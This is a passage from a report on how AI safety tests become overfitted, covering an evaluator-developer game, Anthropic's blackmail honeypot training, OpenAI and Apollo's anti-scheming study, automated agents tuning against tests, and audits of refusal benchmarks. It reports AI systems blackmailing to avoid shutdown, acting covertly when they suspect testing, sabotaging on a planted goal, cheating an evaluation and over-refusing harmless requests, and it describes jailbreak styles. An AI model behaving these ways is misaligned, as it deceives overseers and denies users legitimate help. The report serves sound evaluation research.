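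Several things may explain the mild results. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who use a test only to ask whether their latest attempt clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives another explanation. If competing models make mostly the same mistakes, as the best entries in the photo-quality competition did, then choosing between them on score leaves little room for luck. Tests with many possible answers are also harder to overfit than yes-or-no tests, according to earlier theory cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. Finally, the test sets are large, typically 10,000 examples or more according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021).

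Some of this reassurance carries over to safety testing, for instance to a large multiple-choice biology quiz where the developer looks only at the total score, but much of it doesn't. A set of jailbreaks may contain a few hundred prompts, and each attempt works or fails. With 500 prompts, the margin of error is already six points before the set is reused. Kaggle contestants see only a score, whereas engineers tuning a filter usually read the prompts that got through, which gives them far more information. Incentives also differ, because a contestant who overfits to the public ranking drops in the final one and loses the prize, while a developer that overfits to a release test may never face another test.

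The Kaggle comparison can detect overfitting to particular examples but not to a kind of example, such as the first section's jailbreaks written as plays, because the final data come from the same source as the public data. The ImageNet result is about the order of the models, which can stay the same while every score changes. The order is enough for a leaderboard, but a release gate compares a score with a fixed level.

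Reusing a test when developers see only its scores is probably, then, a fairly small part of the problem for safety suites, and it has the best-understood remedy. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, moving the current one to development use. But a developer that has seen one round knows what sort of test to expect in the next.

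### A game between evaluator and developer

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model what a developer does with that knowledge as a game between an evaluator and a developer. A model gets a score on each task f in a finite set F, and each task has a weight µ(f) for how much it matters to society. A task might be refusing requests written in code, or requests split into harmless-looking pieces. Neither player has to know all the tasks. Each can test some of them, and the two sets may overlap.

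The evaluator first publishes a scoring rule and a rule for choosing tasks, which may involve chance. The developer sees both rules and builds a model. The evaluator then makes any random draw and posts the score. The developer wants the highest posted score, while the evaluator wants the highest average over all of F, weighted by µ, including tasks it cannot test or does not know about.

If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, other tasks add nothing to the developer's score, so the developer has no reason to work on them. The paper proves that no fixed list can guarantee the best outcome unless it covers all of F. The proof takes any model that is not a top scorer on the published tasks and adds a very important untested task at which that model is much better than all the others. That model is now the best one for society, but the developer won't build it because other models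 score higher on the published tasks.

The theorem shows that every incomplete list of tasks fails in some possible world, but not that it fails in ours. If the work needed to pass the published tasks also improves performance on the untested ones, a public suite can do nearly as well as a secret one.

In the simplest random scheme, the evaluator draws a single task from its own set after the developer has committed to a model. The developer's expected score is then an average over every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Take the ten routes to dangerous help from the previous section, and suppose the evaluator can test only four. A developer that doesn't know which four, and thinks all ten equally likely, will work on all ten, so the evaluator gets effort on six routes for which it has no test.

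The paper shows that if the developer's beliefs are wrong, society loses at most 4B·TV compared with the best possible model. B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the developer's probabilities and the true weights µ. It is 0 when they match and 1 when they do not overlap.

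If the ten routes matter equally and the developer thinks them equally likely, TV is 0 and there is no shortfall. If the developer instead assigns a probability of 11.5% to each of the four testable routes and 9% to each of the others, TV is 0.06 and the shortfall is at most 0.24B. A developer that knows which four routes the evaluator holds assigns 25% to each, so TV is 0.6 and the bound is 2.4B. This bound is uninformative because no shortfall can exceed B.

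The bound does not depend on how many tasks the evaluator actually has. In a single round, a developer would put in as much effort for an evaluator with one task and a strong reputation as for one with a thousand tasks.

### Noise against leakage

A score from a single random task is a poor estimate of a model's pass rate because it can only be 0% or 100%. Averaging over k random tasks reduces the variance of the score to about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of scores across tasks. If a model passes half of the tasks, σ is 0.5, and the typical error is about 11 percentage points with 20 tasks and 5 with 100.

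But a larger sample shows the developer more of the evaluator's tasks in each round, so the developer gradually learns which ones to expect. The paper bounds the resulting shortfall at 4B·m/(m+|F|) after the developer has seen m tasks, where |F| is the number of tasks that exist. The table gives this bound for 1,000 tasks.

| Rounds played | Tasks seen, 20 a round | Bound on shortfall | Tasks seen, 100 a round | Bound on shortfall |
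|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.08B | 100 | 0.36B |
| 5 | 100 | 0.36B | 500 | 1.33B |
| 10 | 200 | 0.67B | 1,000 | 2.00B |

The bound becomes uninformative once it exceeds B, which happens when the developer has seen a third of all the tasks. This occurs in the fourth round with 100 tasks a round, and in the seventeenth with 20. The evaluator can therefore use more tasks per round to get a more precise score, or fewer to get a rougher score that guarantees broad effort for longer.

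How fast the developer learns depends heavily on how firmly it holds its first guess. The proof gives the initial belief as much weight as |F| observations, so the first 20 tasks out of 1,000 account for only 2% of the updated belief. The theorem as the paper states it gives the initial belief the weight of a single observation, so the same 20 tasks would account for 95%. A developer would learn much faster than the table implies if it regarded the first round as good evidence about the next one, which seems reasonable when the evaluator keeps drawing from the same pool. Both versions also assume that the developer starts with an accurate view of what matters to society, then abandons it in favour of what the evaluator tests.

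### Correcting the test between rounds

Leakage does no harm if the tasks that the developer learns to expect are the ones that matter. Truong and colleagues therefore let the evaluator correct its pool before each round. The evaluator finds a gap in the pool, and is more likely to find one where tasks are badly under-represented. It then moves a fraction ρ of its sampling weight to tasks near that gap. They suggest that evaluators could find gaps through reports of failures in use or audits of coverage.

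Correction helps in two ways. First, it makes the developer's old observations outdated, so the number that still count levels off at k/ρ. With 20 tasks a round and ρ at 0.1, that number is 200, so the table's ten-round figure of 0.67B becomes a ceiling however long testing continues. Second, it moves the pool towards µ, shrinking the initial gap by the fraction ρ each round.

According to the paper, this can restore alignment in the long run, but the guarantee includes an error term for clumsy corrections. The appendix shows that this term disappears only if each correction spreads over all the tasks and all the tasks matter equally. These conditions describe safety poorly, because help with a pandemic virus matters far more than help with a nuisance. In the paper's simulation to check the theorem, the error term was about 0.4, so the bound on the long-run shortfall could not fall below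 that level. The simulated shortfall did stay within the bound.

Slow correction is also a practical problem. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public suite of tests for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

They also give a formula for the number of tasks to draw each round, which weights variance in the score and shortfall equally. For 1,000 tasks, σ at 0.5 and ρ at 0.1, the result is about five tasks. The typical error of the score would then be 22 points, which might be tolerable on a leaderboard that updates every week, but not in a decision to release a dangerous model. An evaluator whose test decides release would have to draw many more tasks and accept faster leakage.

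### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues simulated the game with tasks modelled on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They fitted a statistical model to the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions, explaining the results by eight underlying skills, and used it to build a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the skills, so it could test only the 90 tasks that involved none of the other four. The developer had a fixed amount of capacity to divide among all eight skills, so improving one left less capacity for the others.

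In the single-round game, publishing the tasks led the developer to put its capacity into the skills that the evaluator could test, and publishing more of the 90 tasks did not remove that limit. With a random draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible outcome for society. The random draw achieved less when the developer knew about fewer skills.

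In 200-round runs of the game without correction, the shortfall kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks each time. With correction, it rose and then fell, and faster correction left a smaller shortfall at the end. The total shortfall over all 200 rounds ranged from below 0.1 to above 7.8, depending on the number of tasks and the speed of correction. The worst results came from drawing many tasks and correcting slowly, which is the default for many public benchmarks, according to the paper.

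The formula for the number of tasks did only moderately well. It recommended about 10 tasks in a run with slow correction, where 3 worked best, and about 12 in a run with faster correction, where 34 worked best. According to the paper, a wide range of choices did almost equally well in the run with faster correction.

In the simulation, only the pool of tasks comes from real data. The developer is a program that makes the best choice the theory allows, so the results illustrate the theory but are not evidence of how real laboratories behave.

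### Which assumptions matter for a release gate

Secret tests are often defended on the grounds that developers know more than evaluators about the dangers of their own models. In the game, secrecy gives developers a reason to use that knowledge, but only on dangers they think the evaluator might test for. Suppose a laboratory cares only about its score and knows that its model gives dangerous help when a request is written as a crossword. It will fix the problem if it thinks the evaluator may also have thought of crosswords. If it has read the evaluator's papers, hired some of its former staff and been through earlier rounds of testing, it may be sure that the evaluator has not, and leave the problem unfixed. The experience that helps a developer find dangers often also helps it predict the test, so an evaluator has to hide the range of its tasks as well as the individual questions.

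The game also assumes that a developer can raise its score on a task only by getting better at the task as a whole. This leaves out leaked questions, special rules for plays, and models that behave well only when they recognise a test. A random draw affects which tasks receive effort but doesn't make that effort deeper, and a developer could respond to a wider range of possible tests by making shallow fixes for more of them.

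The evaluator in the game wants the developer to make a good model, whereas a release gate has to establish whether it did. If the developer works on all ten routes because it can't tell which four the evaluator has tests for, the score still measures only those four. Confidence in the other six depends entirely on a theory about what the developer believed and how it reacted.

Real release decisions also depend on a threshold, whereas the game rewards the developer for every extra point of average score. Suppose a gate draws 20 tasks at random and allows one failure. A developer whose model handles 98% of tasks perfectly and fails the other 2% will pass 94% of the time, so it has little reason to fix the remaining failures. If all tasks carry equal weight, the game counts this as a loss of at most 2%. If the neglected tasks would help somebody start an epidemic, the average is the wrong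 measure, and the evaluator would do better to test those tasks every time and draw only the others at random.

Finally, the game assumes that each player moves once per round and that the developer must accept the score, but a real developer that fails can usually try again. An unsafe model with a one-in-five chance of passing a random draw has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent draws. Random tests therefore need a limit on attempts, much like the budget in Thresholdout, and the evaluator must count attempts across the whole company, not by team or model version.

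## Training experiments that compare the known test with an unseen one

The models in the previous section leave open how far work on a known test improves behaviour elsewhere. Researchers can measure this by training a model against one safety test and then running a different test that was not used in the training. If both results improve by similar amounts, the training has probably changed the behaviour the tests measure. If only the first improves, the developer has overfitted to that test. OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of this kind in September 2025, and Anthropic published two in 2026.

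### Anthropic's blackmail test and its look-alikes

In 2025, Anthropic put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and found that some took seriously harmful actions. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that somebody is about to shut it down and finds evidence in the emails that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its attempts to train this behaviour away.

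*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) mainly measures the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Most of the experiments further trained Sonnet 4, the smaller Haiku 4.5, or one of their base models. Both models were pretrained on general text before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that text could not have included descriptions of them. This rules out one kind of test leakage and makes the effect of training on the test distribution easier to see.

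The team began by training against the test, which it calls an obvious first step. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, each with a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. In some, the model could sabotage a rival AI's work, and in others it could prevent its own shutdown. The team ran the model on these scenarios, used another model to remove every transcript in which it chose the unethical option, and trained the original model to imitate the 10,000 or so that remained. These transcripts totaled about 30 million tokens (short pieces of text, usually a little less than a word).

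All those transcripts showed good behaviour in a situation very like the test, yet misbehaviour on the honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the automatic grader that Anthropic used in its ordinary training worked even less well.

The team next kept the same scenarios but changed the reasoning in the responses. They added an instruction to the model's prompt while it generated responses, for instance to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The model still declined to misbehave, but it spent more of its answer explaining why. In one transcript, it could have altered performance data to correct an unfair comparison. It noted that this would be falsifying records and decided to finish its urgent work, document the problem and object through the proper channels. Training on responses generated with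 the best version of the instruction reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and increasing the data from about 29 million tokens to about 85 million reduced it to about 1%.

Anthropic's unseen test was its automated alignment assessment, a set of automated audits that covers many more kinds of misbehaviour than the three honeypots. Training on the look-alike scenarios did not improve results on this assessment. Kutasov and colleagues show this in a chart and state it in the text without a number.

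The researchers then tried training data in which a user, rather than the model, faces the temptation. The user typically has a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude for advice. In one example, the security architect of a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to give a figure for how much more, explains why the decision belongs to a wider group, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

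Training on 3 million tokens of this advice gave almost the same honeypot score as training on 85 million tokens of look-alikes. On an older version of the automated assessment, the model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour of any model compared. A release gate that used only the honeypots would have treated the two models as equally safe, even though they differed on the unseen test.

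### How firm the numbers are

Whether training data carries over to new situations seems to depend on more than how familiar the data is. The team ran ablations, removing one step at a time from the process Claude used to produce the advice conversations. In the full process, Claude drafted a scenario from a section of Anthropic's constitution (a long document describing how Claude should think and behave), revised the user's message, wrote an answer, and then rewrote that answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Misbehaviour on the honeypots was 2% without the revision of the user's message and 19% without the final rewriting of the answer, which was hardly better than no training at all.

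Advice conversations with unimproved answers therefore did no better than the filtered look-alikes. Answer quality mattered at least as much as the unfamiliar setting. It had also mattered for the look-alikes, where adding ethical reasoning cut the rate from 15% to 3%. The difference the unfamiliar setting made seems to have been on the automated assessment.

In the text, Kutasov and colleagues mention error bars for only one comparison: they say the 2% result without revised user messages is within error of the full process. They say rewriting the answers produced a 19-fold reduction, which puts the full process at about 1%, although their introduction gives zero. Their tests evidently can't distinguish results one percentage point apart.

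The other gaps vary in reliability. If each run is independent, a researcher needs about 235 runs of each model to distinguish 22% from 15% by the usual 95% standard, and about 375 to distinguish 3% from 1%. A few dozen would be enough to distinguish 22% from 3%, or 19% from 1%. The large effects are therefore probably real, but the ranking of the best few datasets is less certain. The team repeated some measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the number of transcripts does not explain the differences.

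These rates also all come from three scenarios, and more runs would not fix that. A thousand runs of the blackmail scenario would give a precise rate for that scenario only.

### When training on the test distribution makes sense

Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder for the developer to detect without reducing it much. The misalignment shows up in about one honeypot run in five before training and one in a hundred afterwards, and the developer may have no other test that detects it. In some ways, the model is safer to have in the laboratory before this training, since everyone knows from its bad score not to release it.

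Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the look-alike scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in tests, but it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than later models did. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weaker evidence than Claude Opus 4.5's, because Opus 4.5 never trained on the look-alikes.

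The team does think direct training is sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak. If a particular string of words makes a model drop its refusals, thousands of examples with that string cover the whole problem, so once the model resists them, few related failures should remain outside the test. The team saw blackmail in a fictional company, by contrast, as a symptom of a much broader problem. But a developer has to decide which kind of fault it has before it knows the cause. A weakness to requests written as plays could be a quirk or one case of a general weakness to fiction.

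A test that a developer has overfitted can become useful again for later models, because overfitting changes the trained model and not the test. Anthropic stopped using the look-alikes, and Kutasov and colleagues now describe the honeypots as held out from the rest of the company's training. That description is accurate for the training data, but the team also chose among many versions of its datasets by their honeypot scores, so the honeypots still influenced what later models learned, as a reused test set does. The scenarios have also been public since 2025, so newer models' training data may well include descriptions of them.

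### Training on documents instead of behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in safety training, almost all of which had consisted of ordinary chat without tools or independent work. They suspect that in an unfamiliar setting the model relied on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. This explanation fits well with the finding that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

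The team therefore tried to change what the model had learned. It generated documents about Anthropic's constitution, styled as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. It then trained a raw model on them before generic chat training. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots. A large, well-built set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another mixture of more than 300 million tokens cut it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

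These rates are for blackmail alone, in models with little other safety training, so they can't be compared with the 3% and 1% for Sonnet 4. The documents share neither form nor story with the honeypots, so the model cannot have improved by learning what a honeypot looks like. The fall from 65% to 19% is therefore better evidence about its general behaviour than an equal fall after look-alike training would be, even though the numbers make documents look like a weak remedy.

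The gain also lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. The team trained several versions of a smaller model this way, some prepared with the documents and one without. The versions that started out better behaved kept their lead on the honeypots and on a light version of the automated assessment. In a separate experiment, the team took ordinary training chats containing harmful requests and added descriptions of tools the model never needed, along with more varied background instructions. This change alone made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the honeypots. Anthropic has applied these methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5.

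### Anti-scheming training and the problem of recognised tests

A model can also get a good score by noticing that it is in a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to measure how much this matters. OpenAI defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers counted covert actions, such as sabotaging a task, underperforming on purpose or deceiving the user.

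The researchers worked with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They built about 950 artificial situations that gave a model a reason to break a rule secretly, and ran the models on them with anti-scheming rules in the prompt. They kept the transcripts in which both the outcome and the reasoning were good, then trained the models to imitate those transcripts with the rules removed from the prompt. They finished with reinforcement learning. This approach is called deliberative alignment because the model learns to reason about the rules before it acts.

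They held out 26 other evaluations containing more than 180 situations. On these, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%. This is a much better result on unseen tests than Anthropic got from its look-alikes. The difference might be partly because the training taught explicit reasoning about rules, as the more successful Anthropic datasets did, and the 950 situations may have been more varied than scenarios built to one plan. The two studies also used different held-out tests, and a set of staged temptations resembles the training data more closely than a broad audit does.

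After training, o4-mini still took covert actions in four of the 26 evaluations, and o3 did so in five. In some cases the model reasoned about the rules but broke them, and misquoted them to justify doing so.

After the training, the models mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of cases for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers edited the reasoning to see whether these remarks affected behaviour. Removing them raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* suggests that the improvement may be behaviour adapted to tests rather than real obedience to the rules.

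A rough worst-case calculation assumes that every trained run in which the model mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action, and that both sets of rates come from the same runs. Without that awareness, o3's covert action rate after training would have been 4.9%, compared with 13.0% before, and o4-mini's would have been 5.8%, compared with 8.7%. Even on these assumptions, the awareness that the models wrote down cannot explain the whole fall for either model, though it could explain most of it for o4-mini.

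The calculation fails if a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, because there is then no remark to edit. The training may have encouraged this, since its 950 situations probably shared artificial features with the evaluations. So the fall from 13.0% to 0.4% is good evidence that the training changed how the models behave in staged scenarios, but weaker evidence that it changed how they behave in real use.

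To study a model with a known flaw, the researchers also trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a hypothetical model called GPT-5, then gave o4-mini the anti-scheming training. The sabotage disappeared in most settings. But when the model believed it was talking to "trusted allies", it still gave misaligned answers 36% of the time. A developer that had not planted the goal or thought to test conversations with allies would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

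Finally, they continued training a model on ordinary capabilities after the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the share of cases in which the model cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. Both rates of covert action are low, but the change means that a safety result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A developer that keeps training a model after testing it needs to test again before release.

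### Letting AI agents tune against the tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do all the tuning. They picked ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and obeying instructions hidden in documents, and assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly read the research literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score. The agents produced 1,601 methods. They had the names of the tests and the model's starting scores, but not the test items.

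A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. If a model starts at 0.577 on a test whose maximum is 1, reaching about 0.79 closes half of the gap. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests, and the agent's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares, which lowers the score for uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of about 32%, and a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

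Chen and colleagues withheld from the agents one more test for each kind of misbehaviour. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this unseen test in all ten cases. Some unseen tests differed more from the known ones than others. The test for hidden instructions put the model in a new setting where it used tools, while the test for power seeking used other games from the same collection.

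The team then used Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test while a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models were safer on almost every kind of misbehaviour and at almost every conversation length. This is stronger evidence than the results on the unseen tests, because the team had used those tests to choose which of the leading methods to audit but did not use Petri to make any choices. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

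These agents tuned hard against known tests, and the gains still carried over to unseen ones. An ablation by Chen and colleagues shows that this depended on having more than one known test. When a team of agents had only one test for resistance to hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two unseen tests it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. The researchers then repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, giving three teams a different test each. Every team made progress on its own test, with the typical agent's best method closing between 24% and 79% of the gap, but on average the winning methods barely changed scores on unseen tests.

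This supports widening a test suite and shows how misleading a release gate with only one jailbreak test could be. But the broad suites succeeded with three to five tests that the researchers chose to be different, such as ones that disguised harmful requests with strings of nonsense, role-play or rewording. Five tests that all used role-play might have worked no better than one.

The agents also raised safety scores by making the model refuse more. On two of the jailbreak tests, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80% and 95% of the gap, while those that passed closed 29% and 43%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The same thing happened when a dozen agents spent a week improving a larger model on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. The highest-scoring version got 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best acceptable one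 got 21.6. Without a check on refusals, a safety suite would have ranked a less useful model highest, and a developer under pressure might loosen those refusals after the tests were over.

### When a higher score stops helping

Chen and colleagues also tested whether moving up the leaderboard still brought improvements outside it. For two kinds of misbehaviour, they took methods from the bottom, the lower part, the middle and the top of the ranking, and audited each with Petri in 100 conversations. A lower rating is safer.

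| Model audited | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement in safety came between the untrained model and the middle of the ranking. For deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than the middling one, although it scored much higher on the known tests. This looks like the situation Majka and El-Mhamdi describe, where a score remains useful overall but stops distinguishing good models from better ones. Chen and colleagues treat the pattern as an open question. The models may have learned all they can from the tests, these small models may be about as safe as they can get, or further training may bring diminishing returns. Four methods for each of two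 problems are too few to tell which explanation is right. If the pattern holds for release tests, a developer that moves a model from a middling score to an excellent one has shown very little about risk, and a threshold near the top of the scale would be hard to justify.

The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive score on the known tests but was significantly worse than the untrained model in the audit.

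The check on general ability shows how tuning can push a score close to a threshold without crossing it. A method failed only if its result was worse than the original model's by more than the margin of error, which with 200 or 300 questions meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten also reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. One such drop could be chance, but ten out of ten almost certainly means that the safety gains came partly from sacrificing ability the check was meant to protect, in amounts just small enough to pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

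A monitoring program found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated the format of a test. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its problem, and none became a method the paper reports. The team could find the cheating because the agents still discussed their plans in their reasoning.

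The study's last experiment is closer to how a company might use such agents. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full safety training.

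But here the agent was tuning against Petri itself, the audit that had served as the clean test for the small models, so the 65% is a score on the tuning target. The team did reject any method that made the model more likely to remark on being tested or to refuse harmless requests, which rules out two ways of scoring well without being safer. Anthropic adds that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training. The anti-scheming study gives reason to think that some would not.

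### When one developer builds both tests

A large gap between the known test and the unseen one is strong evidence of overfitting, whoever built the tests. Anthropic's finding about its look-alikes is convincing partly because the company had no reason to want it. A small gap is harder to interpret, because it shows only that results carry over between those two tests. Chen and colleagues chose unseen tests that probe the same mechanism as the known ones. Their deception tests all concern models that lie under pressure. They note that lying on instruction is a different case, so the study does not show whether the remedy works there.

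The tests in these studies also have an independence problem, because Claude models helped make them. Claude wrote Anthropic's look-alike scenarios and its advice conversations. In the audits of the small models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the scenarios and judged the results, and Claude Opus 4.8 designed the training. If Claude models tend to overlook some kind of manipulation, the training will not cover it, the auditor will not try it, and the judge may not penalize it.

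Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a score of 0% on their honeypots reflects the current suite and that their auditing can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog partly supports this. Researchers there explored a wide range of simulated workplaces beyond the original blackmail scenarios and found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. They found these failures by testing new scenarios, which a fixed held-out test does not do.

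The problem is worse where no good test exists. Chen and colleagues chose misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, so that an automated researcher's mistakes would show up in the scores. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the many research tasks where neither people nor AI agents can easily check the answer. It describes a research programme that works as planned, with no sabotage, and still produces a safety assessment with serious errors that nobody spots. As a result, the developer fails to align the next model but believes it has succeeded. A held-out test from the same programme could contain the same errors.

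Planting a fault, as the researchers did when they gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging GPT-5, avoids part of this difficulty. Because they had made the model unsafe themselves, they didn't need a test to establish whether it was safe, and they could count how often each test missed the fault. This makes the 36% rate with "trusted allies" more informative than another near-zero score. But researchers can plant only the faults they think of, and a fault trained into a model in an afternoon may be easier to remove or find than one that develops over months of ordinary training.

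## Audits of public benchmarks: does a good score reflect lower risk?

An audit of a benchmark examines the test using finished models, whereas the training experiments changed a model and then ran two tests on it. The auditor studies what the questions contain, or alters them in ways that should not affect the scores and checks whether the scores change. Anyone can do this with a public benchmark, and much of the evidence comes from people outside the large AI companies.

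### Warning words and duplicates in refusal benchmarks

A refusal benchmark is a list of harmful requests, and a model scores well by declining them. Two of the best known are AdvBench, with 520 requests, and HarmBench, with 200 in its standard set. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted more than 5,700 papers that cite either one or the main benchmarks derived from them.

Golchin and Wetter compared the lists with real attacks, in which people usually hide their purpose, word the request carefully to get past safeguards, and ask for things that differ from everyday requests. They counted the most common words and phrases in the two lists and found that many make the purpose obvious. Some phrases, such as "commit identity theft", sound criminal in any context, and others, such as "without getting caught", sound criminal after a request for help with something illegal.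 Even an unskilled criminal rarely writes this way, and a model can score well on such a list by learning to refuse requests that contain certain words.

The lists also contain near-duplicate requests. Golchin and Wetter represented the meaning of each request as a row of numbers, then scored the similarity of every pair on a scale where 1 means identical. Over 45% of AdvBench's requests scored at least 0.95 against another request in the list, and over 11% scored at least 0.99, which makes them almost exact copies.

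A similarity level has no fixed meaning, especially for short requests on related subjects, so the audit ran the same comparison on 520 questions from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. At a level of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had less duplication, with 16% duplicates compared with 3.5% in a matching mathematics sample.

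Duplicates make a score look more precise than it is. Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies and had 207 left. If those 207 are independent of each other, the margin of error for a failure rate near 50% is about 6.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for 520 independent requests. Duplicates can also inflate the score. If 30 requests for a guide to identity theft differ only slightly in wording, a model that refuses one will probably refuse them all, and the score will count the same behaviour 30 times.

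When Golchin and Wetter reworded the AdvBench requests to remove the warning words, the average failure rate across ten models rose from under 4% to about 88%.

### Overfitting or a poor test

That gap is far too large to be chance, but the missing warning words may not explain all of it. Disguising a request is itself a kind of jailbreak, so the rewording may have added an attack as well as removing the warning words. The same AI model wrote the new versions and judged the answers, although Golchin and Wetter compared its judgements with those of people.

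The result fits overfitting, since public lists of harmful requests are convenient training material.

Poor benchmark design would explain this equally well. If the requests were unrealistic from the start, any model that has learned to refuse crude requests will score well, even if its developer has never looked at AdvBench. The score then measures a real but minor ability, refusing people who openly state criminal intent.

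A model that had memorised the AdvBench items would do worse on new requests in the same blunt style, whereas one that had learned to refuse blunt requests in general would do equally well. There is some evidence for the second explanation, because the ten models also failed on under 4% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a third public benchmark, after Golchin and Wetter removed the 25 it shares with AdvBench. But this doesn't explain why the models are good at refusing blunt requests. Developers may have trained on that style because the benchmarks use it, or because it is the obvious way to write a harmful request. It would help to know whether the gap between blunt and disguised requests widened with each generation of models after the benchmarks were published, but testing ten models once doesn't show that.

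A failure rate under 4% does not show how often a model would fail against a determined attacker, whether or not it memorised the test items. A person deciding whether to release the model can therefore treat the score the same way in both cases. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because new requests in the old style would help only if models had memorised the items.

Golchin and Wetter also infer that developers' private tests and refusal training "likely" rely on the same warning words. They note that they found the weakness by studying only public lists, yet it appeared in every model they tested, and that developers had judged these models reasonably safe in their own tests. The inference is plausible but indirect. A developer could have a realistic private test, know about the weakness and release the model anyway. And at least one company now tests with more than blunt requests,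 since OpenAI used jailbreaks to test Astra.

### WMDP and the removal of dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Its appeal is that a model that doesn't know how to make a weapon can't explain it, however cleverly somebody asks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions that measures dangerous knowledge and how well attempts to remove it work. Their paper gives 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Other papers use a smaller version, which has 3,668 questions according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026).

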